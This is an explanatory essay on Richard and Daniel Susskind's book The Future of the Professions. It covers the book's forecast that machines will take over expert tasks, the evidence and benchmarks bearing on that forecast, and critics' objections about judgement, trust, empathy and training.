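# The Future of the Professions by Richard and Daniel Susskind: its forecast about expert work and the debate over it

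## The book, its two editions and what it predicts

*The Future of the Professions* is a book by Richard Susskind, a British writer on law and technology, and his son Daniel, an economist. Oxford University Press published it in October 2015 and issued an updated edition in 2022. The Susskinds predict that machines will gradually take over much of the work of doctors, lawyers, teachers, accountants and other experts. They think society should welcome this, because most people cannot afford a good professional.

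### Origins in Richard Susskind's work on law

Richard Susskind wrote his Oxford doctorate on artificial intelligence and law in the mid-1980s. He and Phillip Capper, then chair of the Oxford law school, later built the Latent Damage System, a program that told users whether too much time had passed to bring a certain kind of legal claim. It went on the market in 1988. In a paper that shares the book's title, *The Future of the Professions*, Susskind and Susskind (2018) describe it as the first commercially available AI system in law.

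Richard Susskind's books for Oxford University Press include *Expert Systems in Law* (1987), *The Future of Law* (1996), *Transforming the Law* (2000), *The End of Lawyers?* (2008), *Tomorrow's Lawyers* (2013, second edition 2017) and *Online Courts and the Future of Justice* (2019), according to his profiles at Gresham College and the Oxford Internet Institute. In *The Future of Law*, he predicted that lawyers and clients would come to communicate mainly by email. In a joint lecture at Gresham College, *What will happen when Artificial Intelligence and the Internet meet the Professions?*, Susskind and Susskind (2017) recalled that the Law Society of England and Wales wanted to stop him from speaking in public after he made this prediction. He tells the story to warn professionals against dismissing technologies that look unlikely.

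Richard Susskind began to look beyond law because, after his talks to lawyers, the occasional doctor, architect or accountant would tell him that the same changes were reaching their own field. Daniel, then working on tax, health and education policy in Downing Street, was seeing similar pressures. In 2010 they compared what they had seen and decided to write together. Daniel later became a lecturer in economics at Balliol College, Oxford, and has since written *A World Without Work* (2020) and *Growth: A Reckoning* (2024), according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Daniel Susskind* page.

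As they worked, the Susskinds changed their question. They did not want to assume that the professions have a future, so they asked instead how society produces and distributes expertise. Professionals are one possible answer, and the book sets out seven models, from the traditional one to machines that generate expertise by themselves.

### Professions and the grand bargain

The Susskinds define a profession as an occupation whose members have specialist knowledge, need credentials to enter, work under regulation and share a set of values. Golden (2016), writing for American engineers in *Are Profound Changes for the Profession Ahead?*, thought this a good account of the basics even for readers who reject the forecast. The boundary is loose, and some people doubt that management consulting and journalism are professions. Richard Susskind told Bay, in *Richard Susskind on AI, Book Writing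 With His Son*, that both qualify.

People go to professionals for "practical expertise", Richard and Daniel Susskind's term for knowledge, experience, skill and know-how taken together. Nobody can know everything, so everyone at some point needs help with a problem they can't solve alone. The Susskinds argue that medicine, law, teaching and the other professions are all solutions to this one difficulty, however different they look.

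The Susskinds call the terms on which society gets that help the "grand bargain". Society gives the professions exclusive rights over a wide range of important services, along with a fair wage, independence, the right to run their own affairs, and respect and status. In return, the professions undertake to provide services that people can afford, reach and rely on. They must keep their knowledge up to date, train their members, enforce standards, admit only qualified people, act honestly and put clients' interests ahead of their own. Nobody wrote this bargain down or signed it. Daniel Susskind told Legal Talk Network (2016) that it is a metaphor, close to what political theorists call a social contract.

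The Susskinds argue that the professions no longer keep their side of the bargain. Their services cost too much for most people and organisations, rely on old-fashioned methods, and are hard for outsiders to understand or check. The best experts serve only a lucky few. Daniel Susskind compared this to "a Rolls Royce service for a few" while everyone else walks. The Susskinds trace the problem to a change in how society handles information. The professions developed in what they call a print-based industrial society, and the internet has weakened the reasons for organising expertise that way. A reviewer at Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss new work, considered this link an important step forward.

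The economist Robin Hanson does not accept that the bargain exists. In *Sycophantry Masquerading as Bargains*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, he argued that the public simply defers to prestige. Nurses can do primary care as well as doctors, he wrote, and students could watch videos of the best lecturers, but most people pass over these cheaper options because they like to associate with prestigious professionals. If he is right, capable machines alone would not change very much.

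### Two futures

The Susskinds' forecast is about tasks rather than jobs. A task is a single piece of work, such as checking a contract, and a job is the bundle of tasks that one employee does. *The Economist* illustrated its review with a robot in a lawyer's wig, "Professor Dr Robot QC", and the Susskinds used the picture to show how the change would not happen. They say nobody will arrive at work to find a machine in their chair. Instead, professional work will be broken into tasks, each given to whoever or whatever does it best, a process they call "decomposition".

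The other pair comes from economics. Technology complements workers when it makes their work more valuable, and substitutes for them when it does the work instead. The Susskinds use their own terms for much the same contrast, and these can mislead. By "automation" they mean streamlining the old way of working, and by "innovation" they mean replacing it. In Lippe's *Richard Susskind Q&A*, Richard Susskind's example of automation is a video call with a lawyer, and his example of innovation is an online service that drafts the document without a lawyer.

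The Susskinds describe two futures for the professions. In the first, professionals use technology to do what they have always done, only more efficiently. A doctor sees a patient over Skype, for example, or an accountant uses software for a difficult tax calculation. In the second, machines take over the tasks, working alone or operated by people very different from traditional professionals. The Susskinds expect both to happen side by side now and through the medium term, and the second to dominate in the long run.

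Bates (2016), in *Book review*, quotes the main claim from the book's opening pages, that in the long run people "will neither need nor want professionals" who work as their predecessors did up to the year 2000. This leaves room for professionals who work differently. The Susskinds write of machines taking on "many of the tasks". Richard Susskind described the prediction to Legal Talk Network as the decline of the professions "as we know them", and in the 2017 lecture Daniel spoke of dismantling "parts" of them. In a passage quoted in 2Civility's *Future Law*, they accept that the professions, "or elements of them", should survive where they offer something no system can. They would also reserve some decisions for people on moral grounds, such as switching off life support or passing a life sentence.

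Other passages are much harsher. The Susskinds expect an "incremental transformation" that ends in "a dismantling of the traditional professions", and write that decades from now today's professions will be much less prominent. In a review also titled *The Future of the Professions*, Jackson reports their view that the change will be "fundamental and irreversible". They probably mean that some human experts will remain, doing unfamiliar work, while most people will get most of their expert help in other ways.

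The book's prediction that technology will come to replace professionals more than it makes them more efficient could turn out false. Its prediction that professionals will stop working as they did in the twentieth century is safer, because almost any reform would confirm it.

### What has a date and what does not

The book does not say when this will happen. Richard Susskind confirmed this in Canadian Lawyer's *Richard and Daniel Susskind on the future of law*, and the reviewer in Prospect's *Are only poets safe from robots?* thought the Susskinds were wise not to predict when computers will match leading professionals. The dates they do give are for computing hardware. Bates reports the book's prediction that by 2020 an average desktop computer would have more processing power than a human brain. The Susskinds added in their 2018 paper that, if processing power kept doubling, a desktop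 machine in 2050 would have more of it than all of humanity combined.

Richard Susskind gave a little more detail in interviews. He expected the 2020s to be a decade of redeployment rather than unemployment, with professionals moving into new roles, and told Canadian Lawyer that a "more fundamental decline" could follow in the 2030s and 2040s. A reviewer for practicePRO (2016) likewise took the long run to mean perhaps two to three decades. On that timetable, the absence of large job losses in the professions by 2026 does not refute the book. But the claim is hard to test, because the "medium term" has no stated end and a defender of the forecast can count any slow decade as part of it.

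### The evidence in the book

The Susskinds studied eight fields: health, education, divinity, law, journalism, management consulting, tax and audit, and architecture. They looked less closely at several others, including nursing, dentistry, engineering and actuarial work. They conducted about 100 interviews, some with traditional professionals and some with people trying to solve the same problems in new ways, and read widely, including a lot of online material. They compiled hundreds of case studies, from which they drew eight broad patterns and 30 narrower trends.

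Susskind and Susskind (2016), in *The Death of the Professional*, an extract adapted from the book, describe four of the trends as marking the end of the professional era:

- Professionals do less made-to-measure work and more from checklists, standard documents and systems.
- People bypass the traditional gatekeepers, for example by sharing experience with other patients online.
- Services try to prevent problems instead of waiting for a client to notice one.
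- Clients want more help for less money, a pressure that the authors had noticed in 2004 and 2005, before the financial crisis.

In their 2017 lecture, the Susskinds said that more people had signed up for Harvard's online courses in one year than had attended the university in its history, and that eBay's online system settled 60 million disputes a year without traditional lawyers. The Associated Press used algorithms to produce about 15 times as many company earnings reports as its journalists had written.

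The Susskinds looked for organisations that did things differently for their chapter of cases, "From the Vanguard", so the cases are not a statistical sample. They show that a new way of working is possible, but not how common it is or how fast it is spreading. Most of the figures also count users or output rather than work that professionals lost. For example, if Associated Press went from one report to 15, then 14 of them were reports that nobody had been writing before.

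The material is also mostly British and American, a limit that Werse (2022) notes in *Book Review* the Susskinds acknowledge. Coverage of the eight fields is uneven. The reviewer in SCL's *Book Review* (2015), published by the Society for Computers and Law, of which Richard Susskind was president, felt that lawyers still got the most attention and that teachers, architects and journalists got little. In the case studies, however, tax and audit has about ten pages, health nine and law only five, according to the table of contents at Obálky knih, a Czech catalogue.

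### The editions and the 2022 preface

The hardback, published on 22 October 2015, listed 12 future roles for professionals, including knowledge engineer, process analyst and data scientist. In *Book review*, written for the LSE, Miller (2016) objected that the Susskinds had neglected privacy and security, and suggested roles such as privacy officers and ethical hackers. The 2017 paperback has a thirteenth role, the "digital security guard".

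The 2022 edition adds a 48-page preface and leaves the main text unchanged apart from typesetting changes such as moving the footnotes to the end. In the preface, the Susskinds revisit the eight fields and stand by their projections. Werse reports that they found health care providers more sceptical of AI than accountants and architects were, and that software now generated floor plans.

Their general conclusions were less dramatic than the forecast. Technology had advanced much faster than the professions had adopted it, and what they had adopted had mostly "systematized past practices" without transforming them. They also reported that many experts saw the 2020s as the key decade for transformation. Richard Susskind had similarly told Bay, when the book was new, that the move from automation to innovation would be commonplace in the 2020s.

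By the Susskinds' own account, seven years had mainly delivered the more efficient version of the old professions. They took this as confirmation of their model. The record is consistent with it, since they had expected both futures to run in parallel for some time, but it is equally consistent with a rival forecast in which professionals just keep getting more efficient. The preface also predates the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so the Susskinds were not yet judging the systems that most people now associate with AI.

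The pandemic was the other new subject. Daniel Susskind had told ISACA (2020), an association for IT professionals, that it amounted to a "massive unplanned pilot scheme", with doctors seeing patients online, teachers teaching by video and courts sitting over the internet. In the preface, the Susskinds conclude that the experience lowered resistance to technology and exposed the difficulty of adopting it in a hurry, but did not substantially change their model. That seems broadly right, since a consultation by video is still a consultation with a doctor and counts as automation in the Susskinds' own terms. Werse drew the more awkward lesson that experts are poor at anticipating the conditions in which technology will have to work.

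### First reviews

Early press coverage was largely favourable. In the reviews that Oxford University Press quotes to promote the book, *The Economist* agrees that the professions will change more in the next 25 years than in the previous 75, and Richard Waters of the *Financial Times* praises the Susskinds for demolishing the self-deception of people who compare themselves with machines. Even friendly reviewers had reservations. *Prospect*'s reviewer accepted that machines would match leading professionals but doubted that machines should replace them just because they could. Bates recommended the book but compared its last chapters to a butcher selling Christmas to turkeys.

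## Why the authors expect machines to take over expert tasks

The Susskinds argue that professionals serve most people badly. They also argue that a large part of expert work consists of tasks that machines can do, often by methods no expert would use.

### What they think is wrong with the professions

Jackson lists six failings that the Susskinds find in the professions. Four are their reasons for saying that the grand bargain has broken down: high cost, outdated methods, advice that clients cannot check, and first-rate help for only a few. On cost, they add that experts are scarce but their knowledge is not. Professionals can also disempower clients by discouraging them from working on their own problems, which people often gain from doing. This preserves the balance of power, whether or not the professional realizes it. Finally, too many people lack access to services as important as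 health and education, which the Susskinds regard as a moral failure.

The failings overlap, since the moral one is mostly a problem of cost, and the reviewer at Jotwell noted that these criticisms were not new. Machines would fix some of the failings better than others. The argument from cost is strong because a program, once it exists, can serve another thousand people for little money. The argument from inscrutability is weaker, because a patient who cannot follow a doctor's reasoning may be no better at following a program's. The reviewer also expected some readers to dislike the idea of machines applying the law through algorithms that people cannot see.

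The Susskinds also think critics compare machines with the wrong thing, and that a new service should be judged by whether it is better than no help at all. That test is fair for a tenant who can't pay for a lawyer, but less fair for a patient who might lose a good doctor.

### Breaking a case into tasks

In their 2018 paper, Susskind and Susskind argue that many professionals wrongly see their work as "monolithic, indivisible lumps of endeavor". *The Economist*'s robot, with its wig, stethoscope and ledger, reflects the same mistake, since it suggests that machines will matter only when they can do a whole job. A machine that does one task well already changes what is left for people to do.

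Suppose a homeowner in England finds cracks in her walls. She bought the house ten years ago, relying on a survey that missed the subsidence, and she wants to claim against the surveyor. The usual six years for a negligence claim have passed. Under the Latent Damage Act 1986, however, she may have three years from the date when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, as long as no more than 15 years have passed since the surveyor's mistake. Her solicitor may think of this as one case, but it contains at least eight tasks:

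| Task | Who or what could do it |
|---|---|
| Record what happened and collect the documents | An online questionnaire |
| Work out whether she is still in time to sue | A program that applies the 1986 Act |
| Find similar cases and what the courts awarded | Search software |
| Decide whether a competent surveyor would have noticed the subsidence | Another surveyor |
| Write the letter of claim | Drafting software, with a lawyer to check it |
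| Go through the surveyor's files for evidence | Document review software |
| Negotiate, and advise her whether to accept an offer | A solicitor |
| Argue the case in court if it does not settle | A barrister |

About half of these tasks follow much the same steps from case to case. The Susskinds call such work "routine" and expect many tasks to turn out to be routine once people separate them from the rest. The Jotwell reviewer agreed that even elite lawyers do a lot of routine work. The Susskinds' legal example is COIN, a JPMorgan program that scanned commercial loan agreements. It reportedly did in seconds what had taken lawyers and loan officers about 360,000 hours a year.

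Even when the work is split up, someone still has to notice what nobody asked about. In one example from Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of AI agents on tax work, a client who had moved out of her condo in August 2024 asked whether to complete the sale in October 2026 or January 2027. The agent correctly answered that either date would preserve a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. It did not warn her, as a good adviser would have, that she would lose the tax break if the sale slipped past about the end of August 2027.

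### The AI fallacy

The Susskinds disagree with the many professionals who think that machines can do routine work but can't match their own expertise. Their example is the Latent Damage System of 1988, which Richard Susskind worked on early in his career with Phillip Capper, the leading expert on the Latent Damage Act 1986. Capper explained how he solved problems under the Act, and the developers turned his explanation into a system that non-experts could use.

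In the 1980s, AI developers generally built systems by asking experts to explain how they worked. This method was limited because many experts cannot explain how they do what they do. Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, might have offered a few tips but would have ended up appealing to intuition and experience. The Susskinds write that they therefore thought it impossible for a machine to beat him.

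IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. It could consider up to 330 million moves a second, while a great human player manages about 100 in a turn. Twenty years later, researchers at Stanford trained a system on 129,450 images of skin, and it identified cancers from photographs about as accurately as leading dermatologists. No dermatologist had to explain to it how to recognise a melanoma. The Susskinds describe the system as searching past cases for similar ones but, more precisely, it had already learned visual patterns from the images and applied them to each new photograph.

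The Susskinds use the term "AI fallacy" for the assumption that a machine can match experts only by copying how they think. Patrick Winston, an early AI researcher, told them that "there are lots of ways of being smart that aren't smart like us". They also consider it a mistake to dismiss a system without trying it, or to judge future systems by the limits of today's.

This is a good answer to a lawyer who says that a machine can't do her work because it doesn't think like her, but it does not show that a machine can do the work. Chess has fixed rules, no hidden information and a clear winner. The Stanford researchers had a narrow question and a large collection of pictures with known answers. Much professional work has neither a narrow question nor a large collection of cases with known answers. If the homeowner's solicitor advises her to settle, nobody may ever find out whether she would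 have done better in court, which makes it hard to train or test a machine on the right answer.

Bates made a related criticism in a comment under his review. He thought the Susskinds recognised the importance of tacit knowledge, meaning what people know how to do but cannot put into words, but skimmed over how technology would handle it. They could reply that the question rests on the AI fallacy, because a machine can learn from examples without an explanation. But someone must first have recorded those examples.

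The makers of all three machines needed experts' knowledge, even though the machines did not have to reason like experts. Capper explained the law, grandmasters helped IBM prepare Deep Blue's opening moves, and doctors supplied the diagnoses for the Stanford images.

### Whether the point holds for language models

The AI systems that most professionals now use are language models, which learn by predicting the next words in enormous amounts of mostly human text. Although the most successful machines turned out to be the ones that imitate people, they learn from what experts wrote, and nobody has to write down the steps by which the experts reached it. A model may draft a good contract without reasoning as a lawyer does, which fits the Susskinds' argument that machines can do expert work without thinking like experts.

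Language models depend more on people than Deep Blue did. Deep Blue could calculate its way through positions that nobody had ever played, whereas a language model can pick up errors from its sources and is likely to be weakest where experts have written little down. But language models can do more than repeat what they have read. An internal version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found a new proof about Ramsey numbers, which concern how large a network must be before some pattern is certain to appear, and a computer proof checker confirmed the proof.

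Richard Susskind returned to the subject in *How to Think About AI* (2025). According to Open Legal Blog Archive (2025), he distinguishes "process-thinkers", who care about how a system works, from "outcome-thinkers", who care about its results. His examples are Noam Chomsky, who thought AI almost worthless, and Henry Kissinger, who admired it. The book's reviewer in the Law Gazette suspected that most of the magazine's readers are process-thinkers, because calling AI "a glorified text-prediction engine" lets them conclude that it won't affect them. Susskind calls that conclusion "not-us thinking". He finds that most people can see what AI could do for every profession except their own, according to the ABA Journal's *The Modern Law Library*.

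He is right that clients mostly want results. But one of the Susskinds' own six complaints about the professions is that clients cannot judge the results, which gives them more reason to care about the process. For example, a lawyer who knows that a model produces plausible text has reason to check that the cases it cites exist.

### Seven ways to supply expertise

The Susskinds do not expect a single kind of machine to replace professionals. Their 2018 paper covers all of the book's seven models for supplying expertise except the traditional one.

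- In the traditional model, a professional advises a client directly, as when a solicitor meets a homeowner.
- In the networked experts model, professionals work flexibly through online platforms, such as Doctor on Demand, instead of for one firm or hospital.
- In the para-professional model, someone with less training uses technology to do an expert's task. A nurse practitioner might check a skin lesion with a system like Stanford's.
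- In the knowledge engineering model, developers put experts' knowledge into a system for others to use. The Latent Damage System was one example, and tax software is another. By the time of the 2018 paper, almost 48 million Americans were preparing their tax returns online.
- In the communities of experience model, people with the same problem help each other. PatientsLikeMe, where patients compare symptoms and treatments, had more than 600,000 members.
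- In the embedded knowledge model, the rules are part of the things people use. A solitaire app sends a wrongly placed card back to where it came from, so players cannot cheat. A payroll program that blocked any wage below the legal minimum would work the same way.
- In the machine-generated model, a system produces and shares the expertise with no human involved.

People still give the help in four of these models: traditional, networked experts, para-professional and communities of experience. The Susskinds warn that popular debate concentrates on the machine-generated model. Language models make the categories less distinct. A chatbot that advises a tenant directly comes close to the machine-generated model, but a paralegal who uses the same chatbot to advise the same tenant fits the para-professional one. The model a society ends up with therefore depends on who is allowed to give advice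 as well as on what machines can do.

### How the technical forecasts turned out

The Susskinds based their expectations on four trends: faster computers, more capable machines, devices in more places, and more connections between people. Their 2018 paper gives dates for some of these trends, and not all of the dates proved correct.

The forecast that an average desktop computer would match a human brain by 2020 is hard to check exactly, because nobody knows how much computing a brain does. In a 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith judged that 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second would probably be enough, though he thought much lower and higher figures possible. The best graphics card for home gamers that year could do about 3.6 × 10<sup>13</sup>, and an average desktop computer far less. On Carlsmith's central estimate, the forecast was wrong by a wide margin.

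The prediction that a desktop computer would match all of humanity by 2050 does not follow from the Susskinds' own assumptions. If a computer matched one brain in 2020 and its power doubled every two years, it would double 15 times by 2050 and match about 33,000 brains. It would need to double about 33 times to match eight billion, which would take until about 2086.

The Susskinds also repeated an estimate that 40 to 50 billion everyday objects would be online by 2020. The research firm IoT Analytics put the number at about 12 billion, or about 22 billion including phones and computers. The forecast for driverless cars was more accurate. In 2018, the Susskinds reported that people expected commercial versions within a few years, and Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and has since expanded to other American cities. But progress was slower than carmakers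 had hoped. Ford and Volkswagen stopped funding their driverless car company, Argo AI, in 2022, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in 2024.

The book's errors about hardware only slightly weaken its main argument, which depends on machines becoming more capable, whether or not the computing power is in a desktop machine. The most capable AI runs in data centres, and people use it over the internet. The book's less specific prediction, that a second wave of AI would reach the professions in the 2020s, was correct.

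### Tests on professional work

Researchers can now test the central claim more directly, by giving AI the kind of work that professionals do. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test developed at OpenAI, uses 1,320 tasks that professionals in 44 occupations created from their own work. The professionals had 14 years of experience on average, and a typical task would take an expert seven hours. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals from the same occupation compared a human's work with a model's without being told which was which. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, did at least as well as the human 47.6% of the time. Models lost most often because they had not fully followed the instructions.

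Scores on GDPval rose quickly. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), GPT-5.5 matched or beat the professionals in 84.9% of comparisons in April 2026, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 80.3%. OpenAI created the test and sells GPT-5.5. EconoTimes (2026) noted that OpenAI did not publish a GDPval score when it announced the later GPT-6 Astra.

These results support the Susskinds' claim about tasks, within limits. Patwardhan and colleagues left out physical work and tasks that need a lot of tacit knowledge or involve communicating with other people. They also gave the models all the relevant background at the start, and found that performance fell when they gave less. Human graders agreed only 71% of the time, and could sometimes guess which work came from a machine because Grok's output occasionally included its name.

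The exclusions matter most in medicine, where much of the work is examining and talking to patients. OpenAI's HealthBench, released in May 2025, fills part of that gap with 5,000 conversations about health. The company had 262 doctors write the criteria for a good answer, and an AI model graded the answers against them. OpenAI's o3 scored 60%, the best result at the time. The test covers written advice, so it provides little evidence about the physical side of a doctor's work.

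In law, an AI's score depends heavily on whether the test gives credit for partly correct work. Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, runs a test called BigLaw Bench. Blockchain News reported that GPT-5.5 scored 91.7% on it overall but got a perfect score on only 43% of the tasks. Another Harvey test, LAB, has a measure that counts only the tasks a model passes in full. Noeri's *A New Frontier of Self-Improving AIs* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 18.5% on that measure. Noeri's own specialised system, which it is advertising, scored 40.5%. A draft that is 90% right may save a lawyer hours, but a client without a lawyer may not be able to find the errors.

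Longer projects are harder still for AI agents. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs, uses 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, graphic design and data analysis. Human evaluators compare an AI agent's work with a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent matched the professional on only 2.5% of projects when the test was new. The Decoder reported that Anthropic's Fable 5 reached 16.1% eight months later. GPT-5.5, which did well on GDPval, reached 6.3%.

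The two tests cover different fields, so the length of the work cannot explain the whole difference. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) expected progress on both kinds of test to go with real usefulness. But because the tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained, they thought even high scores would not mean that AI could do a whole profession's work from start to finish.

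## Whether professionals do more than supply expertise

GDPval and similar tests compare the finished work of machines and professionals. Several critics of the book think professionals also have duties that nobody can hand to a machine, however well it does each task.

### Self-government and conflicts of values

Frank Pasquale, an American law professor, argues in *Automating the Professions* (Los Angeles Review of Books, 2016) that the Susskinds confuse the professional's role with the delivery of expertise. Professionals also govern themselves to some degree, and work mainly for clients or patients instead of bosses or shareholders. In his view, they have this freedom because they must deal with conflicts of values that no single measure of success can settle. A lawyer has to fight for her client but also owes duties to the court. A doctor may have to choose between prolonging a patient's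 life and making the time that remains bearable. Pasquale wants a human to be directly responsible for such decisions.

He adds that often "task definition is a critical part of the job itself". This matters for decomposition. The list of tasks for the homeowner with cracked walls began with collecting documents for a claim against the surveyor, but a good solicitor might first discover that she dreads a lawsuit and mostly wants the house repaired, which her insurer might pay for. The Susskinds could answer that finding out what a client wants is one more task, and that a chatbot can ask. But the rest of the list depends on the answer, so whoever does this task shapes the whole case.

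Pasquale draws on the American sociologist Eliot Freidson, who defined a profession in *Theory and the Professions* (1989) as an occupation whose members control recruitment, training and the work they do. In a free market, consumers decide what work gets done and whether it is any good, while managers decide in a bureaucracy. Freidson treated control by the occupation itself as a third possibility, and developed the idea in *Professionalism* (2001). For example, a doctor with enough independence can refuse both a patient who demands antibiotics for a cold and a hospital manager who wants a bed emptied by noon.

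On this view, exclusive rights both reward good behaviour and help make it possible. Freidson thought it almost meaningless to expect people to serve the common good without the conditions that allow them to, such as a reasonably secure income. He worried less about professionals losing their privileges than about them losing the independence to resist others who want to use their knowledge only for profit and efficiency.

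Freidson wrote that professionals' claims are "rarely, if ever, matched by their actual performance". He cited a study of Chicago lawyers by John Heinz and Edward Laumann, who found that lawyers at large firms had less power over their corporate clients than lawyers serving individuals and small businesses had over theirs. The richest lawyers were therefore the least independent. This weakens Pasquale's case as a description of lawyers, but not as an account of what society would want from them.

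### History and culture

Howard Gardner, a Harvard psychologist, welcomed much of the technology in the book but disliked its reasoning. In *Is There a Future for the Professions?*, Gardner (2016) called the book's vision of the future "almost entirely an exercise in rational deduction" that left out history and culture. Climate change, mass migration or war may create problems that call for new professions. Countries also disagree about what professionals should do. Journalists, for instance, work under very different ideas about privacy and criticism of the government, so Gardner doubted that an algorithm from Silicon Valley would work equally well everywhere.

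The point about history makes any long forecast less certain, but it does not show that people will do the new work. The point about culture is harder to answer with better technology. A developer can adapt a system to local customs, but someone still has to decide whose customs it should follow when people in the same country disagree.

After the Susskinds read Gardner's criticism and met him, he agreed in The Good Project's *Revisiting the Arguments of Richard and Daniel Susskind* that many people who could not pay for professionals would be better off with technology. He also agreed that many lawyers and accountants now put their firms' profits ahead of their profession's values.

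### Trust and personal contact

The Susskinds devote a chapter to eight objections. The LSE's reviewer describes their method as cost-benefit analysis, in which the gains from cheaper expertise outweigh what people might lose.

Richard Susskind told Lippe that human professionals must be trustworthy, but that users of other services need only what the book calls "quasi trust". Quasi trust is confidence that a service is reliable, without the duty of utmost good faith that a professional owes. Legal Futures' *Clients are drawn to the advice more than the adviser, says Susskind* reports that, in the paperback's preface, the Susskinds expect a high-quality online service with an excellent brand to provide enough reassurance in many cases.

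Quasi trust is enough for a calculator but not for a free investment chatbot from a company that sells funds, because the chatbot might get every fact right and still steer people towards the company's own products. Gardner made a similar point about Khan Academy, the online teaching service that the Susskinds use as an example. He thought students trusted it because the gifted educator who created it had earned their trust.

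The Susskinds reply that people who value personal contact confuse means with ends. Richard Susskind (2018), in *AI, work and 'outcome-thinking'*, recalled telling 2,000 neurosurgeons that patients really want health, not neurosurgeons. He argued that if scientists developed an affordable vaccine against all cancers, nobody would hold it back to protect oncologists' jobs.

The vaccine is a persuasive example because everyone agrees on the outcome and nobody wants chemotherapy for its own sake. It is less helpful for teaching or counselling, where the relationship may be part of what people want. Flood, a scholar of the legal profession, objected that trusted advisers offer interpretations, connections and ideas that the client would never have thought of, which are not exactly outcomes. Richard Susskind partly accepts this, admitting that what clients want may not be what they need. A service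 that only delivers what clients ask for cannot correct that mistake.

### Empathy

The Susskinds value empathy but think its role in the professions is "often exaggerated", and they say many experts have little of it. They suggest that a para-professional with some knowledge and a gift for sympathy might be better suited to deliver bad news. A blogger on JD Supra, a site for legal writing, objected angrily, recalling that her vet had cleared his schedule and cried with her when her dog was dying. She also asked who would be liable if the para-professional answered a technical question wrongly.

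Neither side expected machines to do so well on empathy. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (2025) reviewed 15 studies, and in 13 of them raters found AI significantly more empathetic than health professionals. The average advantage was about two points on a ten-point scale. The raters were standing in for the patients and judged only text, which leaves out a doctor's voice, face and touch. In one study covered by a later review, *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (2026), 64 patients rated answers to 100 real questions without knowing who had written them. They gave ChatGPT 4.18 out of 5 for empathy and expert physicians 2.70.

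These results count against the claim that only people can write a comforting reply. They are weaker evidence about comforting a frightened patient on a ward, or about whether comfort means as much when the patient knows there is no feeling behind it. *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings* (2026) argues that requiring a machine to feel sets a higher standard than health care normally uses. Health care usually defines empathy as understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding. But the blogger was grateful for something this definition leaves out.

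### Training novices

If machines do the routine work, beginners may lose the tasks they used to learn from. The Susskinds propose a return to apprenticeship. Gardner replied that it takes about a decade to become an expert in any field, and that apprentices cannot replace well-trained people. A long enough apprenticeship would reconcile the two positions, but someone would have to pay apprentices for years to practise tasks that a machine already does more cheaply.

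Experts may also lose skills they already have. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence of this. In that study, Budzyń and colleagues followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI in the three months before it was introduced, and in 22.4% of those they did without it in the three months after. The study was not randomised, so a change in the patients could explain the fall.

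AI may instead help beginners. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reported that trainees who had learned with AI later did better colonoscopies, but the study included only six endoscopists. Hospitals could respond to any loss of skill by leaving the AI switched on, but doctors would still need the skill if the AI failed or someone had to check its results.

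Richard Susskind accepts that a new system must be sustainable, and that society might need to keep some people and processes from the old one to support it. This is a bigger concession than he suggests, because if the machines learn from experts' work, a society that stops training experts may eventually run short of new work for the machines to learn from.

### Better than nothing

The Susskinds argue that critics, besides confusing means with ends, strike the wrong balance between competing values and hold machines to a higher standard than people.

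Jackson reports that when the Susskinds weigh competing values, they think the case for change must always win because professional services are so important and access to them is so poor. Pasquale objects that they let cost override other considerations. A government could instead raise taxes on the wealthy and pay for poor people to see human experts, so poor access is a reason for change but not necessarily for replacing professionals.

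The complaint about asking too much of machines leads to the Susskinds' test of whether a new service is better than nothing. Suppose an insurer has refused two people's claims for £10,000 each, and that such people win 20% of the time without help, 60% with a chatbot and 80% with a solicitor.

Anna can't afford a solicitor, so the free chatbot raises the average value of her claim from £2,000 to £6,000. Ben can afford one, so he needs to compare the chatbot with the help he would otherwise get, and the Susskinds' test doesn't help him do that. With a solicitor, his claim is worth £8,000 on average before the fee. If the fee is £3,000, he can expect £5,000 and should use the chatbot. If it is £1,000, he can expect £7,000 and should hire the solicitor. In that case, he loses out if his local solicitors close because most of their clients have left.

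Even Anna needs evidence that the chatbot is better than nothing. Pasquale points to companies that claimed their apps could help detect skin cancer from photographs of moles. The US Federal Trade Commission took action against the companies because they lacked evidence for this claim. Such an app could be worse than no app, because a patient it falsely reassured might put off seeing a doctor.

Richard Susskind used a stricter standard in 2018, when he expected markets to switch to services that were "demonstrably cheaper, better, quicker or more convenient than the current offering". The same comparison with the current offering is the right one for Ben.

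### The argument about judgement

Many professionals say that clients come to them for judgement, which a machine cannot exercise. In their 2018 paper, Susskind and Susskind answer with an argument that has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People seek a professional's judgement because they face uncertainty.
2. Machines can handle uncertainty, in many cases better than people can.
3. Therefore it does not matter whether machines can exercise judgement, and the objection fails.

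The Susskinds' evidence includes a system that predicts US Supreme Court decisions as accurately as leading legal scholars. It relies on 200 years of case data, with up to 240 variables for each case, rather than on an understanding of law.

Richard Susskind repeated the argument in 2026, in a new introduction to *The Future of Law*. Rose (2026) reports in *Susskind: Judgement will not save lawyers from march of AI* that he thinks asking whether AI can make judgements is "a little like asking whether submarines can swim". In 2018 the Susskinds said that machines could handle uncertainty better "in many cases". Now he says that they can "manifestly and absolutely" handle it, because they learn from vast amounts of data while people rely on their own limited experience. He expects AI to be reliable for most practical purposes by the early 2030s, and thinks that human supervision will then be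 more likely to make the results worse.

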